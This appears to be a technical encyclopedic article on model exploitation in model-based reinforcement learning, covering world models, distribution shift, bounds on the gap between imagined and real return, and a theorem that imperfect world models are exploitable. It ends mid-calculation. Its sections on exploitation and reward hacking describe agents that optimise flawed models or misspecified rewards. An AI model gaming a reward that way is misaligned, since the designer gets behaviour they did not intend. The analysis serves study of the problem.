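# State-distribution shift and model exploitation in learned world models for reinforcement learning

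## Learning to act inside a learned model

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The trials usually take place in the environment, which is the system where the agent will finally have to act, such as a robot's surroundings or a video game. In many experiments the environment is a programmed simulator, but it still counts as real because the agent's final score comes from it.

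Trials in the environment take time and money, and with a car or a patient they can do harm. Model-based reinforcement learning tries to reduce the number of trials by training a world model on the agent's recorded experience. The model predicts what the environment would do next, and the agent practises on these predictions. Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011), in *PILCO*, used 17.5 seconds of experience to train a controller to swing up and balance a pendulum on a real cart. They report that reinforcement learning at the time often needed tens to thousands of trials for one of its simplest standard tasks. But a world model is an estimate from limited data, so an agent can learn to do very well in the model and still do badly at the real task.

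### States, rewards and values

A state is a description of the situation that is complete enough to predict what happens next. For the cart and pendulum, it consists of the cart's position and speed and the pendulum's angle and angular speed. An action is what the agent does at one step, here a push of up to 10 newtons to the left or right. The dynamics of the environment give the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. The reward is a number that the agent receives at every step, and here it is higher when the pendulum is close to upright.

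What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. A constant reward r, received at every step forever, adds up to r/(1 − γ) after discounting. The factor 1/(1 − γ) roughly measures how far ahead the agent looks, which is ten steps at γ = 0.9 and a hundred at γ = 0.99.

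A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state, often with some randomness. Its value function gives the expected return from each state, or from each state and action, if the agent follows that policy from then on. The value of a state equals the expected reward of the next step plus γ times the expected value of the state that follows (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020, *Offline Reinforcement Learning*). Many learning algorithms use this recursion directly, including their current estimate for the next state in the target for the current one. This is called bootstrapping.

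A world model replaces the true dynamics with a learned predictor and often includes a learned reward predictor. Every policy then has two returns, an imagined return in the world model and a real return in the environment.

An agent that sees through a camera isn't given a list of positions and speeds, so many world models compress each image into a short list of numbers, called the latent state, and make their predictions in that form. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) compressed each frame of a racing game into 32 numbers. They then trained a second network to predict the next 32 from the current ones, the action and a memory of earlier frames. For a shooting game they used 64 numbers, and the second network also predicted whether the agent would die on the next frame.

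In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a latent state is a learned summary of the agent's history and need not match the physical state. Two histories may be interchangeable for predicting reward but differ in something that a safe choice depends on. The paper describes a hypothetical robot whose latent state has lost the position of a hidden obstacle, so the model predicts a clear path.

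### The training loop

Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, wrote down the plain version of the procedure:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and store every step: the state, the action and the state that followed.
2. Fit the world model to all the stored steps, so that its predicted next states lie as close as possible to the recorded ones.
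3. Run the policy in the world model. The policy picks an action, the model predicts the next state, and that prediction becomes the input for the following step. The resulting sequence is a rollout.
4. Adjust the policy so that its imagined return rises. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until it stops rising.
5. Go back to step 1 with the new policy, and finish once it performs well in the environment.

Kurutach and colleagues assumed that the reward function was known. If it is unknown, step 1 also stores the rewards and step 2 fits a reward predictor.

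Methods differ mainly in how many times they repeat the cycle and how long their rollouts are. Ha and Schmidhuber collected 10,000 rollouts from a random policy and ran the cycle once. They expected harder tasks to need several cycles, because an agent can reach some parts of a difficult environment only after learning how to get there. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has a fixed set of recordings and no further access to the environment, so step 5 is missing. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, started short rollouts from states in the stored data instead of running long ones from the beginning of the task. They traced the idea to Richard Sutton's 1990 Dyna algorithm, which they describe as using single-step rollouts.

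*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes a modern version, Dreamer. It trains the world model, policy and value function together while the agent continues to collect experience. Its rollouts run for 16 steps in the latent state, and the value function estimates the return after that.

An agent can also use a world model to compare candidate plans each time it has to act, without training a policy in the model. Wang and colleagues distinguish this planning from learning in imagination, and note that a policy trained in imagination can keep the model's biases even when it no longer uses the model.

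### Three collections of states

Between one visit to the environment and the next, the policy changes and the data do not. Three collections of states then drift apart:

- the states in the training data, which the data policy visited in the environment (the data policy being whatever policy or policies did the collecting);
- the states that the current policy visits in the world model;
- the states that the current policy would visit in the environment.

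People use "distribution shift" for any mismatch among three sets of states: those in the training data, those the current policy would visit in the environment, and those it visits in the world model. This obscures their different causes. The training data differ from what the current policy would visit in the environment because the policy has changed, and they would differ even if the model were perfect. The states a policy visits in the model differ from those it would visit in the environment because the model makes prediction errors, which can happen even if the policy has not changed. Both causes contribute to the mismatch between the training data and the states visited in the model.

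Developers usually test a world model on recorded steps held back from its training data. Those steps come from the data policy, so the test measures accuracy on the states that policy visits, whereas policy training uses the model on the states the current policy visits. Kurutach and colleagues found the standard safeguards of supervised learning insufficient for this reason. Those safeguards cover new states similar to those in the training data, but policy optimisation leads the policy to states where data are scarce and the model is inaccurate.

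Designers nevertheless want some shift. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) notes that rollouts under the current policy move the training data towards states that matter for that policy, which speeds up improvement. It also notes that imagined states may stray further from the recorded ones as rollouts get longer.

### Where a gap can enter

Imagined return can differ from real return because of errors in the predicted transitions, the predicted rewards, or the value estimate, or because the policy moves away from the training data.

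When the model predicts a wrong transition, the agent moves to a state that the environment would not have produced, and the next prediction starts from there. Deisenroth and Rasmussen described the worst case, a model that gives a single prediction for every input with no estimate of uncertainty. Once a rollout leaves the training data, such a model's predictions are essentially arbitrary.

A learned reward predictor can assign a high reward to a state that earns little, even when the model predicts every transition correctly. This error could not occur in Kurutach and colleagues' experiments, where the reward was known, but it can occur in Dreamer and in Janner and colleagues' method, which both learn the reward. *RENEW* (2026), on repairing world models, deals only with dynamics. A result about one kind of system may therefore not carry over to another.

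A policy must do something new to improve, so its move away from the data, called policy shift, is not an error in itself. It causes harm through the other parts of the problem. Levine and colleagues observe that the model has to make predictions for unfamiliar states and unfamiliar actions at the same time, generalising from little data.

The value estimate is easy to overlook because it is not part of the world model. With Dreamer's discount of 0.997 and a constant reward, about 95% of the return lies beyond the 16 imagined steps, so the value function has to estimate it. If that estimate were wrong, the policy could be bad even if the model predicted all 16 steps perfectly. Bootstrapping can also spread an error from one state to another. In online learning, new experience can correct an accidental overestimate, but Levine and colleagues warn that such errors build up in offline learning.

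### One wrong number

A small error in a world model can lead an agent to choose the worse action. In an invented example, an agent has two actions. The safe one gives a reward of 0.5 per step forever. The risky one gives 1 per step, but after each reward the agent dies with probability 0.2 and receives nothing more. The world model is correct except that it puts the probability of death at 0.05. The discount factor is 0.9.

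The safe return is 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, in the model and in the environment alike. For the risky action, each further payment is worth 0.9 times the chance of surviving to collect it:

real risky return = 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 3.57

imagined risky return = 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95) = 6.90

A policy that maximises imagined return therefore takes the risky action, which has an imagined return of 6.90 but a real return of 3.57, when 5 was available. The imagined states also diverge from the real ones. After ten steps, 60% of the imagined risky runs are still alive, against 11% of the real ones, so late in a rollout the agent trains mostly on states it would rarely reach in the real environment.

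The size of a model's error does not by itself determine whether the agent chooses the right action. The two actions have equal expected value when the risk of death is one in nine, about 0.11. A model that estimated the risk at 0.12 would be well below the true 0.2 but would still lead to the right choice. This is one reason agents trained in quite inaccurate models can do well.

The figure of 0.05 could come from chance in the data. Suppose the data policy took the risky action 20 times and the model estimates the risk as the share of those tries that ended in death. The risky action looks better than the safe one if there were two deaths or fewer, which happens in about 21% of data sets when the true risk is 0.2. If the agent instead has ten equally bad risky actions, with 20 tries each, the chance that at least one looks better than the safe action is about 90%, and an optimiser will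 choose such an action. Each estimate is as accurate as before, but searching over more actions makes the optimiser more likely to choose one whose risk is underestimated.

Collecting more data from the environment helps here. If the recordings show one death in 20 tries, around 14 more risky steps, with about three deaths among them, would on average bring the estimate above one in nine and return the agent to the safe action. Three deaths do little harm in a video game but a lot on a robot, and an offline learner can't collect the extra data at all. Overestimating the risk is harder to detect, even with access to the environment. If the true risk were 0.05 and the model put it at 0.2, the agent would play safe, collect no new data on the risky action, and keep earning 5 when it could earn 6.90.

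### Model bias, compounding error, model exploitation

Concern about trusting learned models predates the current terms for the problem. In the mid-1990s, Schneider wrote in *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning* that the simplest way to use a learned model is to assume it is correct, and he looked for a method that would account for its uncertainty. Deisenroth and Rasmussen later used "model bias" for the assumption that the learned model resembles the environment closely enough, and cited work from 1997 for the problem. "Compounding error" is the accumulation of mistakes when each prediction feeds the next. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook overview, uses the term for rollouts that become less realistic the further they run from a state already seen.

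The term "model exploitation" came last and, according to the history in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), has no single origin. Kurutach and colleagues described policies that exploit regions with little data. Ha and Schmidhuber called their world model exploitable after an agent in the shooting game VizDoom found a way to stop the imagined monsters from firing. The term became established after the papers by Ha and Schmidhuber and by Janner and colleagues.

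The example shows the difference between model bias, compounding error and exploitation, terms that people sometimes use interchangeably. Trusting the 0.05 is model bias. The gap between 60% and 11% survival after ten steps is compounding error, which would occur even if the agent took the risky action out of habit. Exploitation requires optimisation that leads the agent to take the risky action because the model overrates it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* formalises exploitation as a reversal, in which one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the environment.

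Reward hacking can look like model exploitation from outside, but in reward hacking the stated goal is wrong. Suppose the designer wanted the agent to stay alive but forgot to include that in the reward. With a discount of 0.8 instead of 0.9, the risky action would earn more than the safe one (2.78 against 2.5). Even an agent with a perfect world model would take it and die, so improving the model cannot fix the problem. A faulty reward predictor is a borderline case, because the environment's reward may be what the designer meant and only the learned copy wrong. Comparing the real return with the model's prediction distinguishes the two problems. If the return is lower than predicted, the model is wrong about the environment. If it is as high as predicted and the designer is still unhappy, the goal is wrong.

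## Proofs that bound the gap between imagined and real return

Several proofs bound the gap between imagined and real return in terms of the size of the model's single-step errors. Most build on the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). They were studying how often an exploring agent must try each action in a state before it can rely on its own statistics there.

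The simulation lemma concerns an environment with N states and a model in which every reward and transition probability is within α of its true value. If α is at most on the order of (ε/(N·T·G))², every policy's imagined return is within ε of its real return from any starting state. Here T is the number of steps that still count after discounting, and G is the most an agent can earn in T steps. The number of tries needed for this accuracy grows with the fourth power of N·T·G/ε. This was an advance for the theory of exploration, because earlier guarantees for general environments held only in the limit of infinite experience. However, N is so large for an agent that sees through a camera that the condition can't be met in practice.

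### The lemma and its proof

Later versions get rid of N by measuring the error of a whole prediction at once. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state the result for rewards between 0 and 1. Let ε_R be the largest error in expected reward. Let ε_T be the largest error in predicting the next state, which is the sum, over all possible next states, of the difference between predicted and true probability. A model that puts the risk of death at 0.05 when it is 0.2 is wrong by 0.15 about dying and by 0.15 about surviving, so its ε_T is 0.3. For every policy and every starting state,

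|imagined return − real return| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

The proof takes a few lines. It applies the recursion for values to the model and to the environment and compares the results. Call the largest gap between imagined and real value, over all states, Δ. The gap at any one state has up to three parts:

- The rewards differ, by at most ε_R.
- The model moves a probability of up to ε_T/2 to the wrong next states. Their values differ from those of the right ones by at most 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible return, so after discounting this part is at most γε_T/(2(1 − γ)).
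- The same next state has different values in the model and in the environment. This part is at most γΔ.

Hence Δ ≤ ε_R + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)) + γΔ. Moving γΔ to the left and dividing by 1 − γ gives the lemma.

The square in the lemma comes from multiplying the transition error by the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) twice. A wrong transition can affect all later rewards, which are worth up to 1/(1 − γ), and the model can make such an error at each of the roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps that count. A reward error affects only its own step, so the lemma multiplies it by the horizon once. In an undiscounted task of H steps, the bound is ε_R·H + ε_T·H(H − 1)/4, so doubling the length of the task doubles the reward part and roughly quadruples the transition part.

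### How much of the bound is overcounting

Lobel and Parr showed that the lemma exaggerates compounding error. Its proof lets the model misplace a fresh ε_T/2 of probability at every step, and over a long rollout these amounts add up to more than the whole. But once an imagined run has left the real one, it can't leave it again. They therefore tracked the overlap, the share of probability that lies on the same states in the model and in the environment. After t steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t, which shrinks towards zero but never below it. The resulting bound is

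|imagined return − real return| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

The table compares the two bounds for a model with perfect rewards that misplaces half a percent of the probability at each step (ε_T = 0.01). The last row uses Dreamer's discount.

| Discount γ | Largest possible return | Simulation lemma | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
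| 0.997 | 333 | 554 | 208 |

In the last row, the lemma's bound on the gap exceeds the maximum possible return, so it is uninformative. The tight bound always stays below that maximum, but at 208 out of 333 it is still a weak guarantee.

Lobel and Parr's bound is the tightest possible from ε_R and ε_T alone, because they found a case where the gap equals the bound. In the environment, the agent stays in a rewarding state forever. In the model, it moves with probability ε_T/2 at each step into a trap, a state with no reward and no exit. The risky action in the earlier example involves the same kind of trap. The true gap there was 6.90 − 3.57 = 3.33. With ε_T = 0.3 and γ = 0.9, Lobel and Parr's bound is 5.74 and the simulation lemma's is 13.5.

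The lemma compares one policy's returns in the model and the real environment, but a developer usually wants to know how much worse the trained policy is than the best one. Lobel and Parr bound this loss by twice the gap. They write the loss as the model's error about the best policy plus its error about the chosen policy, minus the margin by which the chosen policy beats the best one in the model. In the example, the model is right about the safe action and overrates the risky one by 3.33. The risky action's return in the model is higher by 6.90 − 5 = 1.90. The agent therefore loses 3.33 − 1.90 = 1.43, which matches the difference in real returns, 5 − 3.57.

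### Errors count where the new policy goes

The lemma as stated needs small errors in every state, including states that nobody has recorded. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) gives a sharper version that shows which errors matter. It writes the gap as γ times a sum over states and actions. Each term is the discounted number of times the policy meets that state and action in the environment, multiplied by the difference that the model's wrong prediction makes to the expected imagined value of the next state. In the example, the risky agent meets the living state 3.57 times in the environment, after discounting. The model overstates the chance of survival by 0.15, and a living agent has an imagined value of 6.90. The product 0.9 × 3.57 × 0.15 × 6.90 is 3.33, which is the whole gap.

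An error adds nothing to this sum if it occurs in a state that the policy never reaches in the environment, or if it confuses two states of equal value. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, give the example of a television showing static in the background. A model that leaves out the static predicts the scene badly but still gives every policy the right return. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) also weights one-step errors by the value function, to bound how much a policy's costs can change between a simulator and the production system.

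But the model needs to be accurate in the states the new policy visits, and its training data came from an older policy. Dann and colleagues point out that a model can be 99% accurate on average and fail on a single transition, which a policy can then learn to visit repeatedly. Suppose one in a thousand recorded steps falls in a certain region of the environment, and the model has an error of 1 there and none elsewhere. Its average error on the recordings is 0.001. If the new policy spends half its time in that region, the model's average error under that policy is 0.5, which is 500 times as large, and no test on held-out recordings will reveal the increase.

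Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put this factor into a theorem. They call the plain procedure "Batch": collect data once, fit a model, and find a good policy in it. They use costs instead of rewards, so lower is better, and assume that the cost function is known. For any rival policy,

cost(learned) ≤ cost(rival) + planning shortfall + ½(c_learned + c_rival) · γC/(1 − γ)² · ε

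Here ε is the model's average error on the training data, and C is the range of the costs. The planning shortfall is the amount by which the rival outperforms the learned policy inside the model. A policy's factor c is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of a pair's frequency under that policy to its frequency in the training data. In the invented case above, c is 500. The bound again includes the squared horizon, now multiplied by the mismatch.

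Ross and Bagnell consider the mismatch factor c_rival unavoidable, because nobody can expect to match a rival policy that spends its time where there are no data. The other factor, c_learned, depends on a policy that does not exist when the data are collected. They expect it to be close to its worst value in practice, because the optimiser steers the policy towards places with little data where the model underestimates costs. If the data come only from running a base policy, c_learned has no upper limit, and the learned policy can be arbitrarily worse than the base policy it was meant to improve. Spreading the data evenly over all states and actions caps c_learned, but the cap grows with their number. The theorem's bound can't be tightened, because it holds with equality in some cases.

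Their way out is to return to the environment. In each round, half the new data come from a fixed exploration distribution and half from running the current policy, and the next model learns from everything collected so far. A model with large errors where its own policy goes now also has large errors on its training data. The factor c_learned drops out, leaving

cost(learned) ≤ cost(rival) + planning shortfall + c_rival · γC/(1 − γ)² · (ε_class + ε_regret)

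where ε_class is the lowest error that any model of the chosen type could reach on the pooled data. The term ε_regret measures how far the successive models fall short of that, and it vanishes as the rounds go on. The guarantee covers the best policy of the whole sequence, or a random pick from it, and extends to the last policy only under further conditions. It can also fail to help, but then the reason is clear: no model of that type fits the pooled data, and the developer needs a richer type. With Batch, a good fit and a bad policy can occur together.

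Ross and Bagnell tested this on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls, using linear models that could not capture the true dynamics exactly. In the hovering task, Batch learned well with only one of three ways of collecting data, while the iterative method eventually did well with all three. An older iterative method, which used an expert's flights only in the first round, improved at first and then stopped improving. They attribute this to the lack of exploration data in later rounds.

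### Separating model error from policy change

Ross and Bagnell's factor compares how often two policies visit each state, and it can be infinite. Janner and colleagues used a quantity that is easier to control, the difference between the policies' action probabilities. Their bound has two inputs. The model error ε_m is the average error in predicting the next state and reward on the states that the data policy visits, taken at the worst time step. The policy divergence ε_π is the largest difference between the current policy and the data policy in any state. Both are total variation distances, which are half the sum of differences used for ε_T, so they run from 0 to 1. With r_max as the largest reward,

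real return ≥ imagined return − [2γr_max(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² + 4r_max·ε_π/(1 − γ)]

An agent that raises its imagined return by more than the bracket is therefore sure to improve in the environment. The proof compares the current policy's real and imagined returns with the real return of the data policy. The first comparison changes only the policy, while the second changes both the policy and the model, so ε_π is counted twice and ε_m once.

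If the policy has not changed, only the ε_m term remains, and the bound on the gap shrinks as the model fits the data better and grows with the square of the horizon. Policy divergence adds to the squared term because different actions lead to different states, where the model is untested. It also adds a smaller term, linear in the horizon, because different actions earn different rewards even in the same state.

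The bracket stays positive even when ε_m is zero, because a model that is accurate on the recorded states can still be wrong on other states, and the proof assumes the worst case for those.

With γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1, ε_m = 0.01 and ε_π = 0.05, the bracket comes to 2,198, while the largest possible return is 100. Even with no policy change, guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 would require a model error of about 0.0005.

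A second bound covers rollouts that branch off from recorded states and run for only k steps in the model:

real return ≥ branched return − 2r_max[γ^(k+1)·ε_π/(1 − γ)² + (γ^k + 2)·ε_π/(1 − γ) + k(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)]

The branched return is the return of a run that follows the data policy in the environment up to a random point and then the current policy in the model. Increasing the rollout length k shrinks the terms with γ^k, which arise because rollouts start from states that the data policy reached. It also enlarges the term with k, because each further step in the model can add error.

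Taken literally, the bound is best at a rollout length of k = 0, which means not using the model at all, as Janner and colleagues acknowledge. Going from k = 0 to k = 1 removes ε_π/(1 − γ) from the bracket but adds (ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ), and each further step removes less and adds the same amount.

Janner and colleagues blamed the assumption about unfamiliar states and measured how models behave there. They trained models on one policy's data, then kept improving the policy and recorded each model's error under the new policies without retraining it. The error rose as the policy moved away from the original, but more slowly for models trained on more data. When the formula uses the measured error under the current policy, ε_m′, its last term becomes k·ε_m′/(1 − γ) and the constant 2 disappears. A first imagined step is then worthwhile whenever ε_m′ is smaller than ε_π. If ε_m′ is half of ε_π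 and γ = 0.99, the formula gives an optimal rollout length of 69 steps. The argument for using a model therefore depends on a measurement of how well it generalises, which the proof only turns into a trade-off. Janner and colleagues used this trade-off to motivate short rollouts.

### Separating reward error from dynamics error

Janner and colleagues count a wrong reward and a wrong next state as one error. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, give them separate terms, for environments without randomness:

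|imagined return − real return| ≤ ε_rew/(1 − γ) + [γL_r(1 + L_π)/((1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π)))]·ε_dyn

Here ε_rew is the reward predictor's largest error in any state, and ε_dyn is the largest distance between a predicted next state and the true one. L_f, L_r and L_π are Lipschitz constants, which limit how much an output can change when its input changes. If L_f is 2, two situations that differ by one centimetre lead to next states at most two centimetres apart. L_r limits changes in the reward in the same way, and L_π limits changes in the policy's action.

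These constants limit how fast a small displacement can grow. If the imagined state is slightly off, the policy chooses a slightly different action, and the dynamics carry both differences into the next state. The displacement grows by a factor of at most L = L_f(1 + L_π) per step, and each step adds a new error of up to ε_dyn. After t steps, the displacement is at most ε_dyn(1 + L + L² + … + L^(t−1)). The lemma requires γL < 1, so that discounting reduces the weight of later errors faster than the errors can grow.

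In an invented example with γ = 0.9, L_r = 1, L_π = 0.25 and L_f = 0.4, L is 0.5. The reward predictor is wrong by up to 0.02 and the dynamics model by up to 0.01. The reward term is 0.02/0.1 = 0.20. The factor in front of ε_dyn is 0.9 × 1.25/(0.1 × 0.55) = 20.5, so the dynamics term is also about 0.20. If the environment reacts more strongly, with L_f = 0.8, the dynamics term rises to 1.13, even though the model is just as accurate and the reward term doesn't change. At L_f = 0.88 the dynamics term is 11.3, and at 0.9 the condition fails and there is no bound. Model errors that are tolerable in a steady system may therefore ruin a long rollout in a system where small differences grow quickly.

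Unlike the bound of Janner and colleagues, this one has no term for policy change, because ε_rew and ε_dyn are the largest errors over all states and actions. Recorded data isn't enough to determine these maximum errors, so the difficulty shifts from accounting for policy change to estimating them.

Timor and colleagues tested the lemma on 525 configurations, each with an environment, a deliberately altered model of it and a fixed policy. In 150 synthetic configurations, the lemma's conditions held by construction. The other 375 were linear control problems with a quadratic reward, which satisfies the conditions only within a limited range of states. The bound held in all 525. The median ratio of the bound to the true gap was about 29 on the control problems and 286 on the synthetic ones. But on each benchmark, the true gap in at least one configuration was within about 0.1% of the bound,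 so dividing the bound by the median ratio would make it fail in some cases. Because the policies were fixed, the test did not cover the optimisation that causes exploitation.

The same paper suggests that error in the dynamics model is likely to last longer than error in the reward predictor as data grows. In a synthetic environment, ten times as much data cut the reward predictor's squared error about ninefold but the dynamics model's by only about a fifth. The paper notes that a reward is a single number while a state consists of many, and that the exact rates depend on the setup.

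### How the training loss affects compounding

World models have a reputation for compounding errors worse than other methods. Jiang finds this puzzling because, in theory, their errors grow no faster with the horizon than those of methods that learn values directly, and sometimes more slowly. (He calls the growth linear because he measures the gap as a share of the largest possible return, which contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ).) He argues that the one-step error is often the wrong kind even before it compounds.

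The simulation lemma requires the predicted probabilities of next states to be close to the true ones. Theoretical analyses achieve this with maximum likelihood, which means choosing the model that gives the recorded transitions the highest probability. If the true dynamics are among the candidates and the data cover the new policy, enough data make the lemma's error small. Many deep-learning systems instead predict a single next state and minimise its squared distance from the recorded one. If a robot arm ends up one millimetre from the prediction, the squared distance is tiny, but the lemma's error is at its maximum because the model gave the true outcome no probability. The squared distance can also be small when the mistake is large, as when a predicted game frame lacks one bullet and is wrong in only a few pixels. Jiang cites work by Talvitie in which models of raw images readily produced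 scenes that the real system could never show, and errors often accumulated badly afterwards.

The squared distance does limit the gap in returns if imagined values are smooth, meaning that nearby states have similar values, because a small error in the predicted state then changes the value only slightly. Timor and colleagues use Lipschitz constants to express this smoothness. In the standard linear control problem, the values are smooth and squared error coincides with maximum likelihood, and the method works both in theory and in practice.

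Some systems avoid predicting images by training the model only to reproduce the recorded rewards over several steps. Jiang calls this the MuZero loss, after the game-playing program MuZero, and gives two cases where it fails. In one, the environment moves to state A or state C with equal probability. Going left gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in C, and going right does the opposite. A false model sends the agent to a state B, where either action gives ½. On data from random actions, the false model has an expected squared error of ¼ and the true model ½, because the true model samples A or C at random and often gets a different state from the one in the data. Training therefore favors the false model, which underestimates the best policy's return as ½ instead of 1.

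In the other case, only the actions in the data are random. A false model predicts a reward of 100 for going right at every one of H steps, when the real reward is 0, so an agent that plans in the model would choose that sequence. The model agrees with the environment on all other action sequences, so only a recording of that exact sequence could reveal the error. With random actions and 20 steps, this happens about once in a million runs. The data still contain every real state and action often enough by the usual standard, and maximum likelihood would find the error with a reasonable amount of data.

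### From a bound to a particular agent

All these results give the largest gap possible given a few numbers about the model and the policy. A particular agent's gap may be much smaller, but a developer cannot work out how much smaller from the bounds. The numbers are also hard to obtain, because the largest error over all states covers states that nobody has visited, and the Lipschitz constants of a real environment are usually unknown.

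Bounds on the absolute gap between imagined and real return don't show which is larger. Janner and colleagues compared the imagined and real returns of a policy trained with their method on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and found them highly correlated. Across their tasks, the model tended to underestimate the real return. Their bound would also have allowed a large overestimate, which exploitation requires.

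The bounds also do not cover errors in an agent's learned value function, because they compare exact expected returns. Ross and Bagnell's planning shortfall would include the harm from such errors, but their theorem takes the shortfall as an input rather than bounding it.

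## Proofs about when a wrong model misleads and when it does not

The bounds in the previous section limit the difference between imagined and real return. Even when this difference is large, an agent can choose the best policy as long as the model ranks the policies correctly. For example, a model that halved every policy's return would preserve their order. But when two policies have nearly equal returns, even a tiny error can reverse their order.

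### Exploitation as a reversed ranking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitation by order alone. Take a fixed reward function, a set of policies, the environment's dynamics and the model's dynamics. The model is exploitable if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

real return of π > real return of π′, but imagined return of π < imagined return of π′

The safe and risky actions from the first section are such a pair. The safe action has a return of 5 in both the environment and the model, while the risky action's return is 3.57 in the environment and 6.90 in the model. The definition involves no optimiser, so "exploitable" means that moving from π to π′ would raise the return in the model and lower it in the environment, whether or not any agent makes that move.

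Two kinds of model escape by definition. A trivial one gives all policies the same return, and an equivalent one ranks all policies exactly as the environment does. An equivalent model can be quite wrong. Suppose the agent in the example takes the risky action with probability p at every step, and the risk of death is d. Its return is

(0.5 + 0.5p)/(0.1 + 0.9pd)

This falls steadily as p rises if d is above 1/9, and rises steadily if d is below 1/9. So every model with a risk above 1/9 ranks all these policies as the environment does, and every model with a risk below 1/9 ranks them in reverse order.

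### Why most wrong models misrank some policies

Only one probability varies in the example. Agreement about every policy is much harder with more states, each with its own action probabilities. The paper's main theorem applies to policy sets that contain an open region, a region where each action probability can change a little in any direction. On such a set, every model that is neither trivial nor equivalent is exploitable.

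The proof compares two gradients. A policy in a finite environment is a list of action probabilities, and the gradient of a return is the change to that list that raises the return fastest. At any policy in the region, the gradients of the real and imagined return can relate in three ways:

- They point in different directions that are not exactly opposite. Some change to the policy then raises the real return and lowers the imagined one. A small step along that change and a small step against it give two policies that the model ranks the wrong way round.
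- They point in exactly opposite directions. Any step that follows one gradient then goes down the other, with the same result.
- They point in the same direction, so small steps reveal no disagreement. If this holds throughout the region, the model is equivalent.

Most of the proof concerns the last case, because it has to show that agreement in a small region extends to all policies. Each return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so if the gradients of two returns are aligned throughout the region, they are aligned everywhere. To be equivalent, a learned model would have to match the direction of the real gradient at every policy, which is unlikely for a model fitted to limited data.

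Restricting the agent to sensible policies doesn't avoid the problem. The theorem covers the set of all stationary policies (those whose action probabilities don't change over time), the set of policies whose return is within any fixed distance of the best, and the set of almost deterministic policies. It also applies to models that predict a range of outcomes instead of a single one, which Ha and Schmidhuber used to make exploitation harder.

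The result assumes finitely many states and actions, which excludes most robots. It also doesn't strictly apply to a neural-network policy with fewer parameters than the environment has independent action probabilities, because the policies such a network can represent don't fill an open region of the space of all policies. The argument about small steps still works for such a network wherever the two gradients with respect to its parameters are non-zero and point in different directions, because two nearby parameter settings then form a misranked pair.

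The reversals can also be tiny. If the model in the example puts the risk of death at 0.12, it ranks all stationary policies correctly, but it can still misrank policies that change over time. One such policy takes the risky action once and plays safe from then on. Another plays safe for 13 steps and then always takes the risky action. The second policy is better in the environment, by 4.637 to 4.600, but the first is better in the model, by 4.960 to 4.951. The model is therefore exploitable on this larger set of policies, though choosing the first policy over the second loses less than 0.04 in the environment. Both policies are worse than always playing safe, in the model as well as in the environment.

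The definition follows one that Skalse and colleagues gave for reward hacking in 2022, in which the dynamics stay fixed and two reward functions rank a pair of policies in opposite order. Their proof does not extend to differences in the dynamics, because the return is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities. The gradient argument applies to differences in either the rewards or the dynamics.

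Every case of exploitation also yields a case of reward hacking. If the model wrongly ranks π′ above π, a new reward under the true dynamics can produce the same ranking. For each state and action, this reward equals the discounted number of visits by π′ minus the discounted number by π. The converse is false. Suppose one reward function rewards pressing a left button and another rewards pressing a right button, whatever the state. They rank "always left" and "always right" in opposite orders, but no error in the dynamics could cause that reversal, because the return depends only on the buttons pressed.

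A finite list of fixed policies contains no open region, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. For rewards, Skalse and colleagues proved that almost any finite list allows an imperfect reward function that changes the ranking without reversing any pair, for instance by creating a tie. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that this guarantee doesn't extend to dynamics, using a task with three policies whose order is the same under any dynamics. No model could mislead an agent choosing among those three, so the counterexample leaves a gap in the theory but doesn't demonstrate a risk. The conditions that make a finite list safe are still an open question.

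### How large a reversal can be

To set small reversals aside, the paper calls a model ε-exploitable if it reverses some pair of policies whose returns differ by more than ε both in the model and in the environment. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces in any one step, which is half of the ε_T used for the simulation lemma. The safe horizon is

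H(ε, δ) = ½[1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

If the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is no longer than H, no reversal larger than ε exists on any set of policies.

If the model ranks two policies in the wrong order, and both the true gap and the predicted gap between their values exceed ε, adding the two gaps shows that the model's errors on the two policies sum to more than 2ε. At least one of the errors must then exceed ε. Lobel and Parr's tight bound limits the error on any single policy. This limit grows with the horizon, and H is the horizon at which it reaches ε.

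For a tolerance of ε = 1 and a model error of δ = 0.01,

H = ½[2 + √400] = 11

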